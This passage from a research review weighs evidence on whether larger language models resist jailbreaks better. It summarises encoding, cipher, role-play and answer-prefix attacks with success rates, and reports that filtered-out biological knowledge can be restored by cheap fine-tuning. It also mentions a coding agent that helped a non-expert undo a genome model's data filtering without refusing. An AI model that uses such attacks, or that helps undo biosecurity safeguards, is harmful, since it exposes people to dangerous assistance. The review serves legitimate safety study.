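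All of these trends run over release dates, so they mix the effects of size, training data and post-training. For parameter count, the best evidence comes from Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, both as released and with their refusals removed. For each version, they estimated

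$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}.$$

Accuracy scores came from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Compliance scores came from a separate set of harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons. Removing the safeguards increased effective dangerous capability substantially. The gap between the versions with and without safeguards grew with model size, since the larger models had more knowledge for safety training to suppress.

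Multiplying rates from two different sets of questions can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 20% of the harmful requests. The product is 14%, but the share of requests it both could and would answer could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on whether it mainly refuses the ones it knows about. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the product becomes 67% and the possible range narrows to between 65% and 70%. The estimate is therefore much more precise for models without safeguards, which are also the relevant ones for measuring how much restricted information a model could reveal.

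A second problem is that multiple-choice scores partly measure skill at taking tests. WMDP offers four answers per question, so random guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. Some of the improvement with size may come from larger models being better at spotting such patterns, but probably not all of it, because models also improved so much on the AI Security Institute's open-ended questions.

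### Filtering the training data

Leading models can hold very different information because their developers trained them on different data. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested whether models could predict the next amino acid from the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins. Only the latest Claude models could, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model Tu ran. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra showed no sign of the ability. The Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins first made public after their training data ended, so they must have learned general patterns as well as particular sequences. Tu infers that Anthropic trained them on large numbers of protein sequences.

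A stronger test of training breadth is to train the same model twice and leave one subject out of the data the second time. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from papers relevant to biological threats, and their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They repeated some of the remaining text so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

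To limit guessing, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge. Filtering had removed most of the measurable knowledge, but there wasn't much to remove, because the researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the original biology test, four points more than a model would score by always choosing the longest answer.

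In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third, while preserving its useful abilities. A filtered model can still hold much restricted information, either because the filter misses relevant documents or because the model learns the same things from permitted ones.

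Neither experiment shows how the effect of missing data changes with model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied this in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and their score was the rank correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements.

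| | Gain in correlation from the smallest to the largest model, viral proteins | Same gain, non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all proteins | 0.196 | about 0.23 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | about 0.23 |

The filtered models got almost all of the usual benefit of size on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. The 36% estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained each model only once. Still, the pattern fits the results they report from two studies of ordinary language models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the target subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues saw the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

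Size and training breadth therefore seem to multiply each other's effects. A larger model learns more from its training data, so it also loses more when a subject is missing. Within the viral proteins too, about 77.5% of the largest model's decline in predicting hidden parts of sequences came from the one family of viruses that the unfiltered model predicted best. Filtering had little effect where the unfiltered model already predicted poorly.

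### Whether a capable model can rebuild what the filter removed

The main objection to filtering training data is that a capable model could work out the missing facts or read them in a document that someone supplies.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second possibility with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A safeguard added after pretraining, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the models on relevant papers, every combination of defences failed. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. That argument is reasonable for a simple fact in an abstract, but weaker for material that takes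 expertise to understand or combine, because a capable model could help a lot with it.

Reasoning is harder to test. O'Brien's models were small, had no instruction tuning and answered one question at a time, so the experiment provides little evidence about a frontier model that can reason at length. The closest evidence comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who further trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting score. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. Permitted data can therefore restore part of a missing ability, at least in protein models, but here it did not fully make up for excluding the viral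 sequences.

An attacker with the model's weights can more directly restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues calculate that a run of that length would cost only about $50 in computing. Restoring their own largest protein model's ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size because larger models had more to recover, even though they learned faster per step. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

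These costs don't include the work of finding suitable data or the skill needed to train a model. For protein models, most of the data is public, and coding agents can now supply much of the skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a person with no expertise in biology used a coding agent to undo the data filtering of an open genome model in one weekend, and the agent never refused. GovAI considers the risk from that model low, since other public models already outperform it.

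## Why safety training can cover less than the model can do

Most of what a model learns in pretraining stays in the model, and developers rely largely on safety training to keep it from revealing the restricted material. Wei and colleagues argue that this training has two weaknesses, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and that making a model larger does not by itself fix them.

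### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that makes the first two aims conflict with the third. For example, some attacks dictate how the answer must begin. That instruction looks harmless, and the model has learned not to refuse harmless instructions. Once the answer has begun by agreeing to help, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation.

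Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the opening that the attack told the model to use. The attack worked on 22% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 when the opening signaled willingness to help, but on only 6% when it was a neutral greeting.

They think scale can't remove the conflict because it comes from what developers train the model to optimise. Their example is the training objective of InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, reinforcement learning adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise

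$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary text}}\big[\log \pi\big].$$

The first term is the reward for giving response $y$ to request $x$, including the reward for refusing a harmful request. The second penalizes moving away from the earlier model $\pi_0$, and the third rewards still predicting ordinary text well. A larger model trained on more data would still have all three terms, so safety training would still trade some safety for the other two. Wei and colleagues add that the same kinds of attack worked on both GPT-3 and GPT-4, although individual prompts needed changes. They suggest that a full solution may require building in human values from pretraining onwards.

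This argument shows that a trade-off exists, but not how large it is. A more capable model may be better at distinguishing the rare request it should refuse from the ordinary text it should continue. Refusing would then barely worsen the other two terms. So scale may well help with competing objectives, though it isn't guaranteed to solve them.

### Mismatched generalisation

The second weakness arises because pretraining covers more than safety training does. When a request comes in a form that safety training never included, the model may answer it without any of the caution it has learned for plain English.

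Scale can widen this gap, because a more capable model can follow requests in more forms and in more combinations of forms. If the number of ways to disguise a request that a model can handle rises from 10 to 20, the number of possible pairs rises from 45 to 190. Safety training would have to generalise just as widely to cover them, and Wei and colleagues see no reason to expect that from scale alone.

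"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that developers need safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to filters around the model as well as to safety training. Human labellers may also struggle to judge disguised requests and answers without help from a model.

### The test on three models

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas in spring 2023 on GPT-4, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 30 methods, including the plain request as a control. Their main set of 32 harmful requests combined all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report with 16 adapted from Anthropic's own attacks on its models. The developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so the models should have been likely to refuse them. The researchers collected one answer for each combination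 of method and request and labelled it by hand.

The researchers then ran the three best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with another 317 requests, all of which both models refused when asked plainly. To avoid tailoring the attacks to these requests, they didn't look at them until they had finished collecting data.

The best single attack succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. On the 317 held-out requests, the best rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude. The most successful attacks on both models combined simpler ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests a combination may work because it can fall outside what safety training covers, even if the model resists each part separately.

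The clearest example of mismatched generalisation was an attack that wrote the request in a standard text encoding. These are the results for the 32 requests:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 3% (1 request) | 34% (11) |
| Refused | 6% (2) | 66% (21) |
| Unclear | 91% (29) | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed to answer a harmless question in the same encoding, while GPT-4 answered it correctly. So the weaker model's low attack success rate reflected poor reading and was weak evidence of its willingness to refuse. Among requests with a clear outcome, the two models complied at about the same rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo with one of three and GPT-4 with 11 of 32. Three requests are far too few to establish that the models were equally willing to comply, but the rise in attack success from 3% to 34% came mostly from GPT-4's better understanding of the encoded text.

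GPT-4 complied with only 3% of the requests in plain language, and it still refused two thirds of them when they were encoded. Its safety training therefore extended to some encoded text, but not to all the encoded text it could read.

Other attacks favoured the stronger model. The first row of the next table averages four role-play jailbreaks from a public sharing site.

| Attack | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Success on GPT-4 |
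|---|---|---|
| Public role-play jailbreaks | 84% | 45% |
| Hostile system message | 88% | 53% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 34% |
| Strongest combination | 3% | 94% |
| Average of all 29 attacks and variants | 26% | 32% |
| At least one attack works | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both follow a role-play prompt, so here they differed mainly in whether they complied. GPT-4 may have recognised the trick more often, but OpenAI had also put a great deal of work into its safety training, and reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The test can't separate these causes. Targeted training may have made Claude v1.3 much more resistant to role-play jailbreaks. Three of the four never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, although it also refused a harmless question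 when it was placed in two of the four prompts.

The overall averages of 26% and 32% depend heavily on the mix of attacks. More role-play attacks would have made GPT-4 look safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more encoding attacks would have made it look less safe. Greater capability changed which attacks worked, but someone who tried every attack could get as many requests answered by GPT-4 as by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

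### Whether stronger models opened new routes

Wei and colleagues made a fairly specific prediction. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow requests in a simple letter-shift cipher, and they suggested that a later model might be able to. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, found that GPT-4o could decode this cipher 98% of the time. The attack succeeded on 24% of their 50 requests, none of which GPT-4o answered in plain English. GPT-4o also decoded every request in the standard encoding from the 2023 test, but complied with only 10%. The new ability arrived as predicted, and safety training seems to have partly caught up with it. (The two studies used different requests and judges, so the drop from 34% to 10% is only suggestive.)

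Less familiar ciphers worked better. Handa and colleagues invented a simple one that all four of their models could usually decode:

| Model | Requests decoded | Attack success, plain English | Attack success, new cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 8% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 48% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 66% | 88% |

Handa and colleagues observe that when two models decode a cipher about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. The last column mostly supports this and is some of the better evidence for the optimistic view. But the small Llama model was already easy to jailbreak in plain English, so its 88% is weak evidence about the cipher's effect. The cipher raised the attack success rate by 40 points for GPT-4o and 58 for Gemini, compared with 6 and 22 for the two Llama models. The models that refused best in plain English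 had the most room to get worse when a request arrived in an unfamiliar form.

When Handa and colleagues added a second layer of encoding, GPT-4o went from the least to the most vulnerable of the four models. The best layered attack succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4o and no more than 46% on any other model. Only GPT-4o could consistently decode the layered requests. The other models' rates are hard to interpret, because Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the requests in the layered test where attacks on it succeeded most often, at 46%. Handa and colleagues think models can infer a request from fragments. The judge, a single language model, may also have wrongly counted some responses as successes.

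A related attack teaches the model an invented code during the conversation. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) tested this attack with codes of varying difficulty. The smaller models refused requests in the easiest codes and produced nonsense in the hardest ones, so the attack worked best with codes of intermediate difficulty. In a test on 35 requests, the more capable model in each family had the higher peak success rate and retained more of its general ability at that peak.

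Their larger test, on 320 requests, gives a less tidy picture:

| Model | Invented code | Any of 11 older encodings | Automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 40% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 28% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 28% | 25% |

In this table, GPT-4o was slightly less vulnerable to the invented code than its smaller counterpart, and Claude 3 Opus slightly less than Haiku. The number of tries also varied, from 20 to 40 per request. The table therefore doesn't show that this attack generally gets stronger with capability. For the Claude models, though, older encodings worked less well on the more capable models while the new attack kept working, as would be expected if safety training covers known encodings but not unfamiliar ones.

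The newest example is an attack in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026), which got only gibberish from older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but harmful answers from several newer ones. Greater capability has clearly made new attacks possible. But these studies selected attacks that exploit a new ability, so they can't show whether a typical jailbreak gets easier or harder as models become more capable.

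Huang and colleagues also propose a different explanation for why such attacks work, which they call "computational overload". Decoding a hard code leaves the model too little of its limited computation to judge whether the request is harmful. If this explanation is right, a stronger model should be safer on any fixed code, because decoding takes up less of its capacity. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, a stronger model would be safer only if its safety training also covered that code. Even if overload is the cause, attackers could use harder codes against stronger models, so the practical risk might be much the same.

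The same paper tested a limited form of parity. Without any filter, its attack succeeded on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using a second copy of Sonnet to check the conversation cut this by only 10 percentage points. The checker didn't block any of 100 harmless requests. But the researchers had only prompted it to look for unsafe content and hadn't trained it on coded conversations. Equal capability wasn't enough in this test, so safety-capability parity probably has to include equal coverage too.

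### Better understanding can also mean better refusals

The main counterargument is that a model that can decode a disguised request can also work out its purpose. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, received a request in the same letter-shift cipher that GPT-4 had struggled with. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified it as a request for help evading the police, noted the attempt to trick it, and refused.

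OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason about the company's written safety rules. It started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and generated examples of reasoning that referred to the rules. It fine-tuned the model on these examples without showing it the rules, so that the model had to learn their content. It then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the rules. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. These results are good evidence that developers can use reasoning ability to improve refusals, but weaker evidence that refusals improve with capability alone, because OpenAI also changed the safety training.

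Rivasseau's jailbreak tests provide some support for the idea that safety training can cover less than the model can do. He ran them with the models' reasoning switched off because, when it was on, the models translated his requests into plain English and their safety training worked.

Safety training can also work in languages other than English. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to between 3% and 8% of plain harmful requests in each of ten languages. The rate was 4% in both English and Telugu and highest in Bengali. However, the study also found that jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate for most models in most languages.

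*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (ICML 2025) argues that models already have enough safety knowledge to resist unfamiliar attacks, but that ordinary refusal training fails to draw it out because it teaches superficial shortcuts. Its evidence is that safety improved significantly when researchers took the best of several answers. Some improvement is inevitable with this method, because generating more answers gives a model more chances to refuse. The result therefore shows that the models sometimes refuse, which is fairly weak evidence that they have knowledge they could use reliably.

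### What "Bigger Is Safer" tested

A more theoretical argument for the optimistic view comes from Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and asked how badly it can do when an adversary shifts the task away from the expected one. (Attackers can exploit in-context learning too, by filling a prompt with harmful examples.) For a simplified model, they derived an upper limit on the worst-case error:

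$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{normal error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + \text{small terms}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the shift, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the task, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the width of the model's attention heads. Attention heads are the parts of the model that relate pieces of the input to one another. The second term shrinks as $m$ grows, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest shift a model can safely tolerate grows with $\sqrt m$, so a model would need to be four times as wide to tolerate twice the shift.

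The derivation assumes a single layer with a simplified form of attention, working on a linear regression problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, to see whether the pattern held more widely. The models labelled texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label. They measured robustness as the largest share of wrong labels at which a model stayed above 70% accuracy.

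With eight examples, this share rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. But with four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model than for the 7-billion one (0.60 versus 0.57), which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's greater depth. Models that did poorly even with correct labels had almost no robustness, whatever their size.

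These tests have two problems as evidence about jailbreaks. When half the labels in a two-way task are wrong, the examples carry no information on average, so a model that still scores above 70% must be relying on what it already knew. The test may therefore measure prior knowledge as much as robust learning. (The paper also describes testing shares only up to one half, so the higher figures presumably come from extrapolation.)

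None of the models had to refuse a request. Instruction-tuned models were no more robust than the corresponding base models once both could do the task, so the measure doesn't appear to reflect post-training. The paper supports the narrower claim that larger models can be harder to mislead about whether a text is safe. Zhang and colleagues call their experiment on real models a qualitative stress test and leave real adversarial prompts to future work.

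### Evidence that would separate the two views

Several studies of models' internal processing suggest that a model can recognise harm without refusing, so better understanding alone may not make it harder to jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) found that in some layers of two small open models, the internal signal for harmfulness was largely separate from the signal for refusal. *HARC* hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal intact.

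*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measured the harmfulness signal during an attack that supplies the start of the model's answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, requests that the model answered scored 0.975 on average and requests that it refused scored 0.966, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones. The model complied even when the signal was high, as the competing-objectives account would predict. With a weaker version of the attack, the signal helped predict which requests the model would refuse, so stronger recognition of harm may still be useful. The detector for this signal was also sensitive to wording, averaging 0.97 on one standard set of harmful requests but 0.49 on others phrased differently.

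*SafeDepth* (2026) reports six cases in which skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance, even though harmful intent was already readable inside the model. These cases show that this can happen, but six are too few to estimate how often it does.

Nobody seems to have settled whether a model that answers a harmful encoded request misses the harm or recognises it and fails to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these possibilities. A model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognises it needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal. Its researchers tried to find out which was happening by reading the models' internal signals, but withdrew the result because their method wasn't reliable enough.

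A behavioural test could still do much to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would give models of different capability the same safety training, check which disguised requests each can decode, and measure compliance only on those. If better understanding helps models recognise harmful requests, compliance should fall towards the plain-English rate as capability rises, even for disguises absent from safety training. If mismatched generalisation dominates, compliance should stay well above that rate until developers train on the disguise or a similar one.

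The test would also need harmless requests disguised in the same ways, since a model that refuses every encoded request would otherwise seem to have recognised the harm. Handa and colleagues did a check like this by rewriting their 50 requests to be harmless while keeping the alarming words. Neither of the two models they report on wrongly refused more than 16% of these with any cipher, although Gemini could barely decode most of them.

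Another approach is to keep the model fixed and vary the coverage of its safety training. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) did this using harmful text that breaks off partway, prompting the model to continue it. Training on three kinds of unfinished text made the model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds, which suggests that it had learned surface patterns rather than a general idea of harm. The training also helped more with complete requests than with the unfinished ones it targeted. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and the pretrained tendency to continue text coherently, so both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described may have contributed to the results.

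## Experiments that vary model size

To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would ideally train the same kind of model at many sizes, with the same text and safety training each time. Few can afford that, so most studies compare models that one developer released together. These models usually share an architecture, safety methods and most of their training text, while their parameter counts vary by a factor of ten or more. Larger models are usually also more capable, so these experiments can't separate the effect of size from the effect of capability.

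### What a family controls for

The effect of size is hard to see when comparing models from different developers, because they differ in so many other ways. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five developers, on 250 harmful requests. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers (rank correlation −0.64), but chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 62% of the requests, while Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did so for 31%. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to establish that.

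Models in the same family can also differ in their safety training. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dialogue Injection Attack* that the training data ends in March 2023 for Llama 3 8B and in December 2023 for Llama 3 70B, so Meta may also have used newer safety data for the larger model. Researchers add other differences, for example by running small models on their own hardware and large ones through a hosting company.

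### Two early results

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to talk Anthropic's models into offensive or harmful answers, and collected 38,961 attempts. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types:

- plain models, with no safety measures;
- prompted models, which imitated example conversations with a harmless assistant;
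- rejection-sampling models, which wrote 16 answers and showed only the least harmful, as scored by a separate "preference model" that Anthropic had trained on crowdworkers' choices;
- models that Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the preference model's score.

The preference model also scored how harmful each conversation became. By that measure, larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack, while size made no clear difference for the other three types. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any type.

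This weakens the result, because the only measure that showed a trend was the kind of score Anthropic had trained those models to maximise. But the human ratings were noisy and could have hidden a real trend. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original crowdworker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The preference model also grew with the model it trained, so the largest model had the most capable preference model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rejection-sampling models showed no trend even though their preference models grew in the same way. At 52 billion parameters, the reinforcement-learning models scored as well as the rejection-sampling ones. Perhaps larger models made fuller use of the preference model's feedback.

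Two years later, in *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters against four attack methods. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families. Success rates were similar within each family but varied greatly between families. For example, attacks that search for a string of text that jailbreaks the model succeeded 31.8% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B. The rate was 5.9% on a different 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained specifically to resist such strings. They concluded that training data and methods affect robustness far more than size does.

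HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the resulting code doesn't work, so this finding is about whether models comply. For copyrighted text, however, an answer counts only if it contains the actual text. Attacks requesting such text succeeded more often on the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce it.

### Size with and without safety training

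Howe and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes by testing mostly classification instead of conversation. Even a tiny model can learn to identify spam emails, so they could compare Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on the same tasks. (These counts are slightly lower than the official ones because the researchers replaced each model's output layer.) They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

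Four of the six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more helpful of two replies, and choosing the more harmless of two replies. The other two were artificial tasks that involved checking whether two strings matched and whether one word was longer than another. In a seventh task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 were given harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether they answered.

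All three attacks added a string of text to the input. One tried random strings, one used the model's gradients to search for an effective string, and one built up a string piece by piece without gradients. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had handled the input correctly before the attack, so the model's ordinary mistakes didn't count toward the attack success rate. Most jailbreak studies don't exclude these mistakes.

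Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on the word-length task. Within Qwen2.5, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

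The pattern was much clearer in the chat models, where every increase in size made them harder to attack. Unlike the classifiers, they had received safety training. Before any attack, the smallest refused only about 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%, but the scoring rule removes that difference. The rule probably even favours the smallest model, since the requests it refused were presumably the most obviously harmful.

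Howe and colleagues suspected that larger models learn more from safety training, and tested this with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from that pool and ordinary data. Five rounds cut attack success rates on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it without extending it.

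Larger models also generalised better when the attack changed slightly. After training against strings at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the string appeared a little earlier, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. But no model reliably resisted a string at the very beginning. In one test, only the small models gained much protection against the gradient attack from training on random strings.

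The same experiments allow a comparison of the attacker's and defender's costs. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Over the range tested, the relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{\,b}, \qquad b < 1.$$

If $b$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues.

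That is a long extrapolation from spam filters, and it assumes that the defender trains against the attack being used. The defender's returns were worse when the attack was new. The two compute figures also have different units, because the defender trains once while the attacker uses compute on each input. A low $b$ shows which side gains when both double their compute, but not which side uses more in total.

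Together, these results suggest that size helps mainly by making safety training more effective. They could also explain why the two early studies had conflicting findings, since model families differ in how much safety training they received and what it covered.

### The same requests at every size

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reported a steep effect of model size in conversation. Pal put 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. Both phases used the same requests, so the difference in success rates shows what the templates added. The table gives success rates for the two model families Pal tested at several sizes. The last column subtracts every reply that was neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, as if the judge had wrongly counted all of them as successes.

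| Model | Plain request | With template | Log-odds shift | With template, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 15.3% |

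With a template, the largest Qwen2.5 model was about as likely to comply as the smallest one was when asked plainly.

Which model the templates affect more depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's rate rose by 59 percentage points and the largest one's by 10.8, so by that measure the small model seems far more sensitive to jailbreaks. As a ratio, the large model seems more sensitive, because its rate was multiplied by 7 and the small model's by 6. Both measures depend heavily on the starting rate. A rate of 1.8% is unlikely to rise by 59 points, and a rate of 70% can't double because it would exceed 100%.

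Pal therefore used log-odds. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, which has no upper or lower limit. If $p_1$ is the success rate for plain requests and $p_2$ the rate with templates, the shift is

$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

For the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, this gives

$$s_{0.5\text{B}} = \ln\frac{0.708}{0.292} - \ln\frac{0.118}{0.882} = 0.886 + 2.012 = 2.90,$$

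$$s_{72\text{B}} = \ln\frac{0.126}{0.874} - \ln\frac{0.018}{0.982} = -1.937 + 3.999 = 2.06.$$

The templates multiplied the odds of success by about 18 for the small model and 8 for the large one. If the small model's odds had grown only by the large model's factor, its success rate would still have risen from 11.8% to about 51%. Most of its 59-point rise therefore reflects its starting success rate.

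The shift was between 1.7 and 2.9 across all twelve models. It averaged 2.33 for the six smaller models and 2.00 for the six larger ones, but this gap may come from the judge's errors. When Pal corrected for a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, the gap fell from 0.33 to 0.03. Pal assumed these error rates rather than measuring them, but the correction shows that small judge errors could account for most of the gap, since false positives distort low success rates most.

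On Pal's evidence, larger models resist jailbreaks better mainly because they refuse more reliably to begin with, and templates weaken refusals by a similar factor at every size. The models' ranking barely changed between the two phases.

The size effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because the models differed in more than size. Pal ran every model below 8 billion parameters locally, after compressing its weights to 4 bits each (quantisation), and reached the larger ones through hosting services. Compression can weaken refusals, and a hosting service may add filters. The services also used their own randomness settings. The 70-billion-parameter Llama comes from a different generation from the two smaller Llamas.

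These differences matter most for the biggest drops. The log-odds of success with templates fell by 0.84 between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which Pal ran in the same way. They fell by 1.98 between the 7-billion and 72-billion models, but the hosting also changed.

Judging errors could account for much of the smaller drop. One person re-checked about 80 replies per model and agreed with the automated judge least often on the models with the highest success rates. Subtracting every unclear reply leaves the two smaller Qwen2.5 models almost level, at 39.7% and 38.9%. This correction is deliberately harsh, since some unclear replies may have contained real help. Pal correctly notes that the gap between small and large models remains after the correction, but the small and large models were also hosted differently. Running one model under both hosting setups would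 show how much hosting matters, and Pal names this as the decisive missing test.

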